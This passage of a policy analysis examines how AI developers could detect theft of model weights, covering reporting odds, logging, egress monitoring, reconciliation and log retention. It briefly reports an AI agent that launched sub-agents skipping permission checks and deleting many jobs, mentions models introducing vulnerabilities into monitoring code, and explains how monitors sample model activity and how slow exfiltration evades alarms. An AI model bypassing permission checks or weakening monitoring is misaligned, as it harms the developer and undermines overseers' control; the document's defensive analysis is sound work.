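Of the steps a developer controls, noticing the theft matters most because it has the lowest starting probability. Perfect honesty would barely change the chance of a report, so heavier fines for concealment would do little on their own. No single improvement would make the absence of a report good evidence that no theft occurred, because most thefts would still go unreported after failures at other steps. An 80 per cent chance of a report requires each of the five steps to succeed about 96 per cent of the time.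 Changing one value at a time probably understates the benefit of keeping logs, because old logs also give investigators more chances to notice a theft later.

The harm condition matters more than any other factor. If a theft has a 5 per cent chance of meeting it, even a developer that detected every theft and reported every one that qualified would report only one in 20, and a year without reports could not lower the estimated chance of a theft below 9.5 per cent.

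A longer clean record can be misleading too. If the risk of theft is 10 per cent every year, independently of earlier years, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 41 per cent. Five years without a report lower that to 38 per cent if 9 per cent of thefts lead to a report, and to 10 per cent if 80 per cent do. A developer with weak detection and five clean years has therefore probably been exposed to more theft attempts than a developer with one clean year, but its longer record gives an auditor little more evidence.

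These figures overstate how much the absence of a report shows, for two reasons. First, the 9 per cent chance of a report includes reports that arrive at any time, and because of right truncation many would not have arrived by the end of the first year. If half had, the estimate after a year without a report would be 9.6 per cent. Second, the figures apply to the authority that receives the reports. California keeps its reports confidential, so if one in five became public, an outsider would have to use a 2 per cent chance of seeing a report.

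An auditor can still learn something about particular kinds of thief from the absence of a report. Suppose the 10 per cent prior is split equally between extortionists, whose thefts lead to a report 80 per cent of the time, and spies, whose thefts lead to one 5 per cent of the time. After a year without a report, the chance of theft by extortionists falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, while the chance of theft by spies stays at about 5 per cent.

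### Known thefts of weights

The publicly known thefts fit this pattern. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI writing and image tools, and files containing its image model soon circulated online. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Only NovelAI's case involved a break-in. In all three cases the weights became public, so nobody needed logs to discover the leak.

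There is no publicly confirmed case of a state copying a leading model's weights and keeping them secret. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a theft has only a small chance of becoming known, given the chain above.

Linwei Ding's quiet copying of Google files is the closest case to a hidden weight theft. Ding, an engineer, began in May 2022 and took more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors did not allege that he took weights. In December 2023 Google caught him uploading more files and accepted a signed assurance that he had deleted them. Later that month it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google then searched his past network activity and found uploads that had ended about seven months earlier. If it had kept only 90 days of logs, it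 might have found none of those earlier uploads. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Other incidents came close to the weights without reaching them. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, a group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by guessing its online location, helped by data from a breach at a contractor and by one member's own contract work. The group could use the model but did not take it. Anthropic had also accidentally left almost 3,000 documents publicly accessible in its blog's publishing system, as Higgins (2026) described after *Fortune* broke the story. An outsider who looks can find an exposed web page, but not a copied file on an intelligence service's server.

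Defenders of breach reporting can call this a limited success, since accidents, extortion and careless attacks do come to light and are probably more numerous than state thefts. Public reports also help others connect events. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew who was responsible. DW reported that the company's co-founder, Clement Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because of the agent's sophistication. OpenAI then came forward. A legal duty makes such disclosures less dependent on a company's goodwill.

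Sceptics answer that counts of reports measure detection rather than theft. Suppose developer A has a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft and would report 60 per cent of thefts, while developer B has a 10 per cent chance and would report 9 per cent. A would then report a theft about three times as often as B, although its weights are half as likely to be stolen. A regulator who ranked the two by their reports would wrongly rate B as more secure. The sceptics are right about such comparisons, and their objection is strongest for espionage. Regulators still need the reports to learn of the thefts that companies do detect, but they need an estimate of r for each developer before they can use the count.

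### What developers tell investors

Developers also have to describe their risks under legal liability in securities filings. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus from the company that owns xAI, names source code and model weights among the assets that attackers could compromise. It warns that states and spies sustain operations "for extended periods" and sometimes gain access to SpaceX's systems or those of its suppliers. It also acknowledges that SpaceX may miss an attack, giving "no assurance" that the company's security processes will be effective in "promptly or effectively detecting" attacks. These warnings cover rockets, satellites and customer data as well as AI, so they don't show how well SpaceX monitors the weights in particular.

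*The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) lists the warnings about China in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October. The filing calls weights high-value targets for state espionage and says that third parties have tried to copy or extract Anthropic's models, including by sending them systematic queries. The summary in *The China Clause* mentions no actual theft of weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a more informative disclosure, that the company delayed training a new model to strengthen its protection against weight theft. Such a delay is expensive, which suggests that Anthropic took the threat seriously and thought its existing protection inadequate for that model. The delay does not show whether anyone had already copied an earlier model.

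Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and that misaligned behaviour could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. That code could include the logging and alarm software that the first steps of the chain depend on. A flaw that a model introduced there, deliberately or by mistake, could reduce both the chance that a theft is recorded and the chance that anyone notices it.

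The law limits how far a company can hide a known breach behind general warnings. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it already knew of two intrusions linked to SolarWinds. If a developer presents weight theft purely as a future risk, an auditor can infer that its management probably knows of no material theft, but not that no theft has occurred. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the SEC's rule on material incidents should now apply to it too.

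### What a report is worth when it comes late

The chain treats a report after two weeks and a report after two years as equal, although much of a report's value depends on speed. Suppose a stolen model gives the thief an advantage for a year, until anyone can obtain something as good. If discovery times are exponentially distributed with a median of 122 days, and the developer reports at once, the authorities have an average of 58 per cent of that year left to respond. With a median of two years, they have 15 per cent. If we include thefts that never lead to a report, these averages fall to 5 per cent with the shorter median and 1.4 per cent with the longer one.

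Within days of a theft, a government could try to trace the copy and warn the owners of software that the stolen model might attack. After two years, the thief may already have used the model to find and exploit software flaws or to train its own models, and a report could not undo either.

A year may be too short a guess for how long a stolen model stays valuable. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best released model and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Thieves who copied such a model could keep their advantage after several public releases. Even after a better model is released, a stolen copy remains dangerous until equally capable models without safeguards are freely available.

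A late report also lets a government correct its view of what a rival state can do. Officials who believed a foreign laboratory had caught up through its own research would have to reconsider if they learned it had started from stolen weights. They would need to know which model it took, but the records needed to establish that may no longer exist.

The thief's method can remain useful long after the model has lost its value. If the intruder used a firewall flaw that nobody has fixed, other developers are still exposed, and a warning helps them even if the theft is old. Arnold and Llerena point out that society bears the cost of reporting without most of the benefit if the information stays in a state agency with little authority. That objection is especially strong for late reports, because their remaining value depends mostly on what other people do with them.

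The victim may benefit most from a report of an old theft, because an intruder who stole one model may have kept a way back in, as the intruders in Operation Highland did. A developer that discovers one therefore has to assume that the same access still works until it has shown otherwise. If the access does still work, a report about an outdated model can help protect the current one.

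## What a lab must log to see its weights being copied

A theft of weights that no machine recorded cannot lead to an alarm, an investigation or a report. A developer that wants such records has to first list every place where the weights exist, then decide which events to record at each place, and then look for equipment that records nothing. After that, it can add up the data that leaves and compare the list of copies with the records.

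### Listing every copy

A developer usually knows where the official copy of its best model is, but it may not know about all the others. RAND advised developers in 2024 to bring all copies together on a small number of monitored systems. The list should cover at least six kinds of place:

- **Training checkpoints.** A training program saves the unfinished model at intervals so that it can restart after a failure. A program that saves every four hours for 90 days writes 540 checkpoints, and the last few are almost as valuable as the finished model.
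- **Main storage.** Besides the finished model, this holds versions with extra training and compressed versions that run on fewer chips. A search for exact copies of the original file will miss both.
- **Backups.** These often have their own administrators, and a backup can survive long after the company has deleted the original.
- **Inference servers.** These machines run the model for users. They load the weights into memory, and many also keep a copy on a local disk so that they can restart quickly. A server that crashes may write part of its memory to a file.
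- **Partners' clouds.** A cloud company that sells access to the model may hold the weights in its own data centres.
- **Researchers' machines.** Staff may copy a small or old model to a laptop or test server for an experiment and forget about it.

The register should list each copy's model version, location, size, owner, purpose, encryption key and planned deletion date. A developer can find forgotten copies by searching its storage for very large files and checking which accounts have ever received a key.

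Weights suit this kind of accounting better than a developer's other secrets. Research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so no register could list every copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation can be enough to pass on some insights.

### Events to record at each place

| Place | Events to record | Possible sign of theft |
|---|---|---|
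| Training checkpoints | Every file read, with the account, machine and number of bytes; changes to read permissions | A read by an account that has no part in the training run |
| Main storage | File reads, releases of decryption keys, copies to other storage accounts | A complete read when no server was starting up |
| Backups | Restores, exports, administrator logins | A restore that nobody requested |
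| Inference servers | Logins, new programs, copies of memory, key releases, outbound connections | An administrator's session on a server that rarely has one |
| Partners' clouds | The same storage and key events, plus access by the provider's own staff | Access by a support engineer without a support request |
| Researchers' machines | Arrival of weight files, use of removable drives, uploads | An upload to a personal cloud account |

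Releases of decryption keys are probably the most useful events to log. If a developer encrypts its stored weights, a thief who copies the file also needs the key, and the system that hands out keys can record each request. There are few enough requests for people to review. Microsoft had no comparable record for the signing key that Storm-0558 stole, so nobody knows how the group got it.

Copying is harder to log on a running inference server, because the weights have to be unencrypted in its memory. An intruder with administrator rights can copy them from there without reading a file or requesting a key. The only records may be of the intruder's login, the program they ran and the traffic they sent out.

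The developer also has to record changes to the login software on every machine that can reach the weights. Altered login software can hide an intruder's sessions, as it did in Operation Highland, so a separate system has to compare the installed programs with known good copies.

The developer should also log changes to its logging. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's review, describes a setting that left the work of about 50,000 outside contractors without filters for biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. It also stopped the system from recording which messages the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A developer can avoid this failure by recording every change to a monitoring setting in a system that the setting does not control.

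Labs need to log what AI agents do, just as they log what employees do. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee, whose use of AI the company was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Copying a file would not have left even that clue. The log therefore has to identify both the agent and the person who started it.

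### Equipment that cannot run EDR

A developer that relies on EDR will lack records of much of what a skilled intruder does on edge devices and hypervisors. Mandiant has seen attackers use network equipment for almost an entire operation, from initial exploration to data theft, without touching a monitored laptop or server. Some used the devices' own traffic-capture functions to collect passwords. The devices have little storage, and some malware runs only in memory, so restarting a device can destroy the evidence.

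The developer can usually still have an edge device send its administrative and application logs to a central system, including records of logins, configuration changes and restarts. Equipment on either side of the device can record its connections. A firewall passes on other machines' traffic but rarely needs to open connections of its own, so a regular connection from the firewall to an unknown address is worth investigating. Mandiant also recommends scanning for uncatalogued devices, since companies often install such equipment and forget about it.

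Mandiant regards a hypervisor's own logs as the only remaining way to detect unauthorised access, tampering with snapshots (saved copies of a virtual machine) and unapproved virtual machines. These logs should go to the central system together with records of disk clones and exports, which the virtual machine's own logs would not record. A developer can also compare the virtual machines that exist with the ones it meant to create.

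Large AI clusters often run without hypervisors, but they have a similar blind spot in the management controller. This is a small separate computer, found in most servers, that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. It cannot run EDR either, so its logins and commands also have to go to the central log.

### Adding up what leaves

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. A thief would have to send data at a conspicuous speed to copy it quickly, but could avoid this by taking longer.

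| Time taken to send 1 TB | Average speed | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.6 MB per second | 1,000 GB |
| 14 days | 830 KB per second | 71 GB |
| 122 days | 95 KB per second | 8.2 GB |
| 393 days | 29 KB per second | 2.5 GB |

Spread over 122 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's espionage cases, the theft needs 95 KB per second, less than an ordinary video call. An alarm set at 10 MB per second would catch only a thief who tried to finish within about 28 hours. The slow theft is still more than 100 times as fast as the copying of Bulgaria's government documents, so a company can see it by adding up the data transferred over time.

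Suppose the developer raises an alarm when any outside destination has received more than 100 GB within 30 days. The 122-day thief would trigger it on the thirteenth day, with about a tenth of the model gone, which is of little use by itself. But he could avoid the alarm by sending 99 GB every 30 days, which would take about ten months, or by dividing the data among ten destinations, so that each received only 25 GB in 30 days.

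The developer therefore needs totals that never reset, for each source as well as each destination. In the example with ten destinations, the source storage system or account would still have sent 100 GB by the thirteenth day. A short list of permitted destinations makes the totals easier to read. OpenAI described such a control in a 2024 account of its research infrastructure, where network rules allow outgoing traffic only to predefined addresses.

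Some copying bypasses the internet connection where a company would normally measure outgoing data. If the weights are in a commercial cloud, a thief can copy them to his own account with the same provider, and the data may stay inside the provider's network, so the lab must also count copies between storage accounts as egress. A drive carried out of the building doesn't add to any egress total, so only the register, the file-read log and physical checks could reveal it.

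Outgoing data is hardest to count at inference servers, because they exist to send data out. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends 4 MB of text every second. The slow thief would add 2.4 per cent to that. The developer can subtract the text it knows it sent to customers from the total that left the servers, but the subtraction has to be accurate to within about 2 per cent, and formatting and encryption add to the size of each answer.

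A cleverer thief could pose as a customer and receive pieces of the weights disguised as answers, and the totals would still match. To catch this, the developer has to check that the answers came from the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, reports a prototype that tests whether outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to protect the integrity of its models' output, but a reliable test would also greatly limit how much data a thief could hide in answers.

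### Limits on outgoing data

Some developers limit the rate of outgoing data as well as logging it. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls, which it called more experimental than its other measures. They limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights and can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even an attacker who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to steal weights before being detected.

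In February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the controls make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It has not given a figure for the limit in either description, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. For the theft of a 1 TB model to take more than a year, a developer would have to keep all unexplained outgoing traffic below about 32 KB per second. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality, would let the thief finish in half the time.

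A limit on outbound data slows a thief but does not reveal the theft. If the developer has no other way of noticing it, the theft will still succeed, even if it takes a year. Building the controls may help as much by improving detection as by slowing theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that the work had forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

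### Comparing the register with the logs

The register lists the copies that should exist, and the logs record what happened to them. Reconciliation means regularly comparing the two and investigating every difference.

Suppose the storage system logs 212 complete reads of a model on one day. The deployment system recorded 210 groups of inference servers starting up, and the backup system recorded one copy, which leaves one read unexplained. A server may have crashed while starting and tried again, a researcher may have run an unregistered test, or an intruder may have copied the weights. No single log would have triggered an alarm, because authorised accounts normally read weight files.

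The same method works for several other pairs of records:

- key releases against approved requests for access;
- the virtual machines that exist against those on the company's list;
- the weight files that a search finds against the register;
- the bytes that left the inference servers against the text that customers received.

Requiring a second person's approval makes it easier to spot when someone reads more of the weights than they need. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, a second person has to approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. An auditor can then check whether the employee read roughly as much as the stated reason required. If someone requested access to test one checkpoint and read 40, the mismatch is evidence that something is wrong.

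The company should treat any mismatch between its register of copies and what it finds as a security event from the start. It should name an investigator, set a deadline, require a written conclusion, and preserve the relevant logs before they are routinely deleted. If it instead corrects the register to match what it finds, it may list a thief's copy as legitimate.

Reconciliation also has legal consequences. An unexplained complete read that stays open for months could arguably amount to the reasonable belief or suspicion that starts the reporting deadline in New York and under the EU Code, although New York would still require a death or injury. Managers may therefore prefer not to make the comparison. An auditor should ask for the list of past mismatches and how the company resolved each one. A large developer with no mismatches in a year has probably not been looking, since crashes and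 forgotten experiments alone would produce some.

The method fails when neither side of the comparison has a record of the copying, for example when an intruder copies weights from a server's memory and sends them out through an unmonitored device. It also depends on honest register keepers, because an administrator who can both read the weights and edit the register can remove the mismatch his copying created.

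### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed official list of security measures for weights. They are in Appendix 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Of its 25 measures, four bear directly on noticing a copy:

- a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights;
- access controls on those devices, with alerts if somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device;
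- EDR, intrusion detection (software that looks for signs of attack, often in network traffic), or both, on all networks and devices;
- a security team that monitors EDR alerts and responds to breaches.

The Code also calls for signatories to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and to decrypt them only into temporary memory. A signatory that does this already has a system that releases keys, so it could log the releases with little extra effort, but the Code does not call for that log.

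An intruder can avoid the alert on unmanaged devices by first copying the weights to a company-managed server they already control, then sending them out in small pieces. The Code calls for limits on the output of interfaces that have access to the weights, but not for running totals of outgoing data. Appendix 4 also sets no retention period for logs, so a signatory could record everything and delete it after a month.

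It does not mention reconciliation either. But the register is meant to provide "accountability over all copies" of the weights, and it can hardly do that if nobody checks it against the copies that actually exist. The AI Office could reasonably ask signatories how they check it.

Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible for equipment that cannot run EDR and has to be covered by network monitoring instead. In the model report they send to the AI Office, signatories must justify each replacement and describe all their security measures and how these meet their goal. They must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about a developer's logging, while the public sees only what the company chooses to release.

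The measures in Appendix 4 that protect the weights themselves apply to "unreleased" parameters, and the whole commitment stops applying once a model is weaker than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model.

### What developers have published

Other recent guidance covers how hard a model should be to steal in more detail than which records to keep. Thiergart and colleagues argue that frontier developers need data-centre standards that are written for their own uses, can be updated, and reduce productivity as little as possible. Mandiant's 2026 logging advice is more concrete, but it is for companies in general and does not mention registers of weights.

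Anthropic's February 2026 account of its own practice lists ten notable controls, including egress limits, approval by a second person, rules that stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, and central logging with automatic anomaly detection. The list omits which events the company logs, what share of its machines send logs, and how long it keeps them. According to rud.is, the ten controls were the same in August, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. An auditor who sees the public version should assume that any of the ten may have a gap.

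These protections also leave out the people whose copying would be hardest to see. Anthropic excludes states that use new kinds of attack and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic may still detect such a thief through its central log, but it does not claim that it would.

Anthropic's roadmap sets 1 January 2027 as the target for comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people and models. Anthropic describes this as moving toward an "eyes on everything" state, so its records were presumably incomplete as of October 2026. This disclosure is more useful than a general assurance because an auditor can ask in January 2027 what the records still leave out.

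Weights hosted in partners' clouds will remain difficult to monitor. Anthropic said in 2025 that partners who host its models have to provide equivalent controls, including audit logs. But the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the thief could work for the partner. The partner's log would then be weak evidence. The developer can keep control of the decryption keys and record their release itself, so that it has one record the provider cannot edit. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

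### What the logging costs

The most important records for weights, those of file reads, take up little storage. Suppose a 1 TB model consists of 200 files, and 1,000 groups of inference servers each load it once a day. That produces 200,000 file reads a day. At about 1 KB per record, a year of records takes up 73 GB, less than a tenth of the size of the model. If the storage system instead writes a record for each 8 MB piece of a file, the same loads produce 125 million records a day and about 46 TB a year. The developer can avoid most of this by combining the records into one entry for each file and machine, as long as the entry keeps the total number of bytes read.

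Monitoring every laptop, server and internal connection costs far more, and the usual way to save money is to examine only a sample. rud.is lists the sampling rates of Anthropic's monitors for its models' internal activity, which range from 100 per cent for some kinds of traffic to 0.02 per cent for the least suspicious. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models because of incidents that all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. Sampling is not enough for weight files, because if a developer recorded file reads at that rate, a thief who read all 200 files of a model would have a two-in-three chance of leaving no record.

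People also have to read the results. In early 2026, an AI model that Anthropic used to monitor its coding tool flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher then read summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. A similar arrangement could work for weight records, although each filter may discard the entry that shows the copying.

Employees may object to the monitoring, and so may customers whose data passes through the same systems. Anthropic let a small minority of staff opt out of its coding monitor, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could offer. Tracking copies of weights is less intrusive, because a company needs to know only which account read which file, when, how many bytes left, and where they went, not the content of messages or customers' conversations. These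 records still reveal when people work and what they work on, and European employers may have to consult staff representatives before collecting them. A developer could reasonably allow exemptions on ordinary laptops but not on machines that can access the weights.

The most serious objection is that a central log gives an intruder something new to steal. It shows where every copy is, which accounts can read it, and which machines send no records, and the register of copies is even more useful to an intruder. Salt Typhoon's interest in court-ordered wiretaps suggests that spies do look for monitoring records. The software that collects logs is also a risk, because it runs with high privileges on many machines. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, reached their victims through Orion, a monitoring product.

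These risks are a reason to design the records carefully more than a reason to keep fewer of them. The developer can let machines add entries to the log but not read or delete them, and it can give the log its own administrators, who have no access to the weights. It can also keep the register apart from the log, so that an intruder who reaches one does not automatically get the other. If the developer kept none of these records, an intruder would need longer to find the weights, but the developer would have little chance of learning that he had found them.

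## How long to keep logs and how to protect them from an intruder

A developer that logs every read of its weights can still lose the evidence before anyone looks at it. Many victims of the BRICKSTORM intrusions had already deleted the logs they needed.

### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies installed in American organisations. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the cases Mandiant had investigated since March 2025. The main targets were law firms, technology companies, online software providers and outsourcing firms. The intruders read the email of selected people, in some cases developers and system administrators, and downloaded source code. Yoder and colleagues think the spies may also have wanted material for finding unknown software flaws and a route into their victims' customers.

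The intruders put BRICKSTORM on equipment that could not run EDR. In several cases they started with a network device and moved on to vCenter, the program that manages a company's VMware virtual machines. There they cloned servers that held passwords, took what they needed and deleted the clones. In one published log, an intruder created and destroyed a clone of a login server within 28 minutes. The intruder never switched it on, so the security software inside it never ran. vCenter recorded each step, but a company that keeps vCenter's logs for 90 days would have lost this record after that.

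The intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases that was longer than the victim kept its logs, so investigators could not establish how the intruder had entered, and the victim could not be sure it had closed that route. In at least one case, investigators could show that the intruder had used a previously unknown software flaw. In other cases, they often had only signs that the intruder had worked from edge devices early on.

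Logs also matter after the clean-up. Mandiant recovered one copy of the BRICKSTORM backdoor that intruders had installed after the victim began its investigation. It was set to make no connections until a date months ahead. A company that kept detailed logs only during its investigation might have stopped collecting them before the backdoor first connected.

### Choosing a retention period

To compare retention periods, a developer can estimate the share of intrusions it would discover while records of the first day still existed.

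Suppose that spies' dwell times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the dwell time follows a bell curve. This shape allows for a few extremely long cases. Mandiant's espionage median of 122 days can serve as the middle. Mandiant does not publish the spread, so assume a value of 1.2, which puts about two thirds of intrusions between 37 and 405 days. The share discovered within a retention period of R days is then

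share = Φ( ln(R / 122) / 1.2 ),

where Φ(x) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For 90 days, ln(90/122) is −0.30, dividing by 1.2 gives −0.25, and Φ(−0.25) is 0.40. That matches the earlier estimate of 40 per cent from an exponential distribution, but the two diverge for longer periods.

| Retention period | Median 122 days, spread 1.2 | Median 122 days, spread 2 | Median 244 days, spread 1.2 |
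|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12% | 24% | 4% |
| 90 days | 40% | 44% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 58% | 40% |
| 1 year | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| 18 months | 89% | 77% | 75% |
| 30 months | 95% | 84% | 86% |
| 5 years | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The column with a spread of 2 shows how much the results depend on the assumed spread. Mandiant's 2025 cases fit a spread of about 2, but they mix extortionists with spies, so the spread for spies alone is probably smaller. The last column allows for right truncation by assuming that the true median is twice the published one. In that case, a developer with a year of logs would lack logs from the first day of the intrusion in more than a third of the cases it discovered. All three columns leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers.

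Mandiant advises companies to base how long they keep logs on the average time they take to detect an intruder, so companies that detect intruders faster can store logs more briefly and cheaply. That is sensible for ransomware but risky for espionage, because a company's average includes only the spies it caught. Keeping logs briefly also makes those intrusions look shorter than they were, so the statistics of a company with 90 days of logs may seem to justify keeping only 90 days.

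As a general minimum, Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' activity for one year, security events for 90 days and background information for 30 days. Mandiant says even 360 days would not cover an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. A single figure for a company's retention period can be misleading, because EDR products often keep their alerts for 180 days or more but the detailed activity behind them for only 7 to 30 days. An auditor should therefore ask how long the company keeps each kind of log. Mandiant suggests copying a filtered set of EDR records to long-term storage, starting with logins, programs run, access to sensitive systems and increases in permissions.

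For weights, the most important records are those of file reads, and they are small enough to keep for years. At the 73 GB a year in the earlier example, five years of them would take up 365 GB, little more than a third of the size of the model, so storage cost is no reason to delete them. Protecting employees' privacy is a better reason, but a developer can do that by limiting who may search the older records.

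### What happened to the US government's 30-month rule

The US government tried a long retention period for logs and abandoned it within five years. After the SolarWinds intrusions, the White House budget office, OMB, issued *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), usually known as M-21-31. It required civilian agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them at once, and then for another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. It set shorter periods for a few kinds of data, including 72 hours for full copies of network traffic. Agencies had until August 2023 to comply in full.

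GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, found that 3 of 23 agencies had reached the top tier for event logging by the deadline, and 17 were still in the bottom tier, "not effective". The scale was harsh, because one lagging system kept a whole agency in the bottom tier, and an official at one such agency said it had met 98 per cent of the basic requirements. But the shortfall was real, and 17 agencies said they needed more storage. One estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply without extra money for contractors. The Labor Department's security chief said the work was "potentially going to cost us quite a bit of money", according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*. Congress had appropriated nothing extra for it.

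For one agency, most of the added cost came from collecting more logs rather than keeping them longer. It collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year, about 2,600 terabytes in all. To comply, it expected to collect 70 terabytes a day and keep them for 30 months, about 64,000 terabytes in all, or 25 times as much. Keeping only its existing logs for 30 months would have required 2.5 times the storage.

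In May 2026 OMB rescinded the rule. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) calls keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now be able to search their logs for six months and retrieve them for a year, although the memo's rating scale requires only three searchable months for an "advanced" grade. Cloud.gov, a federal cloud platform, has adopted the six- and twelve-month periods in its *Retention policy*.

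OMB had a good case for collecting less, but a weaker one for a general minimum of one year. The new memo also requires logs that show how an attacker got in and how much data was affected, but a year of logs would not show how the attacker got in for an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Agencies may keep logs for longer, and OMB told CISA to recommend periods above the minimum. CISA published its guidance in August and encourages operators of critical infrastructure to measure themselves against it too, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. If an AI developer says it meets the federal standard, an auditor can conclude only that it has at least a year of logs.

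### Protecting the records

Long retention does not help if the intruder can edit the log. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that erased its own entries from the login and audit records of Linux machines. The group stayed hidden for several years, partly because the victims had little EDR coverage and recorded little network traffic.

The most useful protection is to send each log entry to a separate store as soon as the machine writes it. Suppose an intruder takes over a server at 02:00 and wipes its log at 02:20. If the server forwards its log hourly, with the next transfer at 03:00, the record of the login is lost, whereas forwarding within seconds would have saved a copy. M-21-31 required forwarding in near real time. The 2026 memo lets agencies keep logs in different places, as long as the central security team can readily access them.

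Forwarding cannot preserve events that the machine never recorded. In Operation Highland, the altered login software could leave out the intruders' sessions. Software of that kind could also write a false entry that names an innocent employee, and the log store would keep it like any other. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password also leaves entries under an employee's name, without altering any software. The defence is a second record from equipment the intruder does not control. If a network switch recorded a connection to a server at 02:00 and the server's log shows no login, somebody should find out why.

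An intruder may stop a machine from forwarding its logs. Mandiant recommends an alert whenever a log source stops sending unexpectedly, and M-21-31 required agencies to investigate such interruptions promptly. The alert won't catch an intruder who hides only his own entries while the machine keeps sending the rest. It also won't detect a device that never sent logs, so the developer has to compare its list of log sources with its list of equipment. Restarts and faults will set off many of these alerts, and staff who see dozens a day may stop looking into them.

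Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before a set date, including an intruder with a stolen administrator's password. But it also preserves false entries, and it allows any entry to be deleted once the date arrives. An intruder who can change the settings could also shorten the retention period for new entries and wait for it to end. The 2026 memo's highest grade requires two approvals before an agency disposes of logs. A developer should apply the same rule to any change in the retention period.

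If the log store has its own administrators, a single stolen password is not enough to copy a model and remove the evidence. This protection fails if they and the model's administrators depend on the same login system or keep their passwords in the same place. In one BRICKSTORM case, the traces suggested that the intruder had used a tool to extract every password in the victim's password vault. Log administrators therefore need their own login system, with physical security keys. This still does not stop two employees who work together, or a manager who orders a deletion.

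**Synchronised clocks.** Investigators use timestamps to match events on different machines. The storage system in the earlier example logs 200,000 file reads a day. If its clock and the login server's differ by five minutes, about 700 reads could match a suspicious login. M-21-31 required timestamps to the millisecond and a satellite clock as the reference. An intruder can still change the clock on a machine they control, but the log store can expose this by recording when each entry arrives.

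Cryptography can prove that nobody has changed a log since a certain date. The log store computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each entry and includes the previous entry's hash in the calculation. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. If the developer gives the latest hash to an outside auditor each day, even its managers cannot rewrite earlier records unnoticed. The method cannot show that the entries were true or complete when the machines wrote them.

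### What investigators can say when logs are missing

When a company has no logs from the start of an intrusion, investigators look for evidence in data kept for other purposes. Backups are among the best sources. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backup images. Windows servers also keep a separate list of attempted connections, which often goes back much further than their ordinary logs. These sources can show when an intrusion happened and which machines the intruder reached, but they seldom show what the intruder copied.

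Suppose a developer finds a backdoor on a storage server on 1 December and has 90 days of logs. The backdoor is in the server's 1 April backup but not its 1 March backup. The backups therefore show that the intruder installed it in March and could have reached every model stored there since. The logs contain no record of copying since early September, but the developer has no logs from before then and cannot tell what happened between March and September. A legal duty to preserve evidence from the day of discovery would save only the last 90 days of logs.

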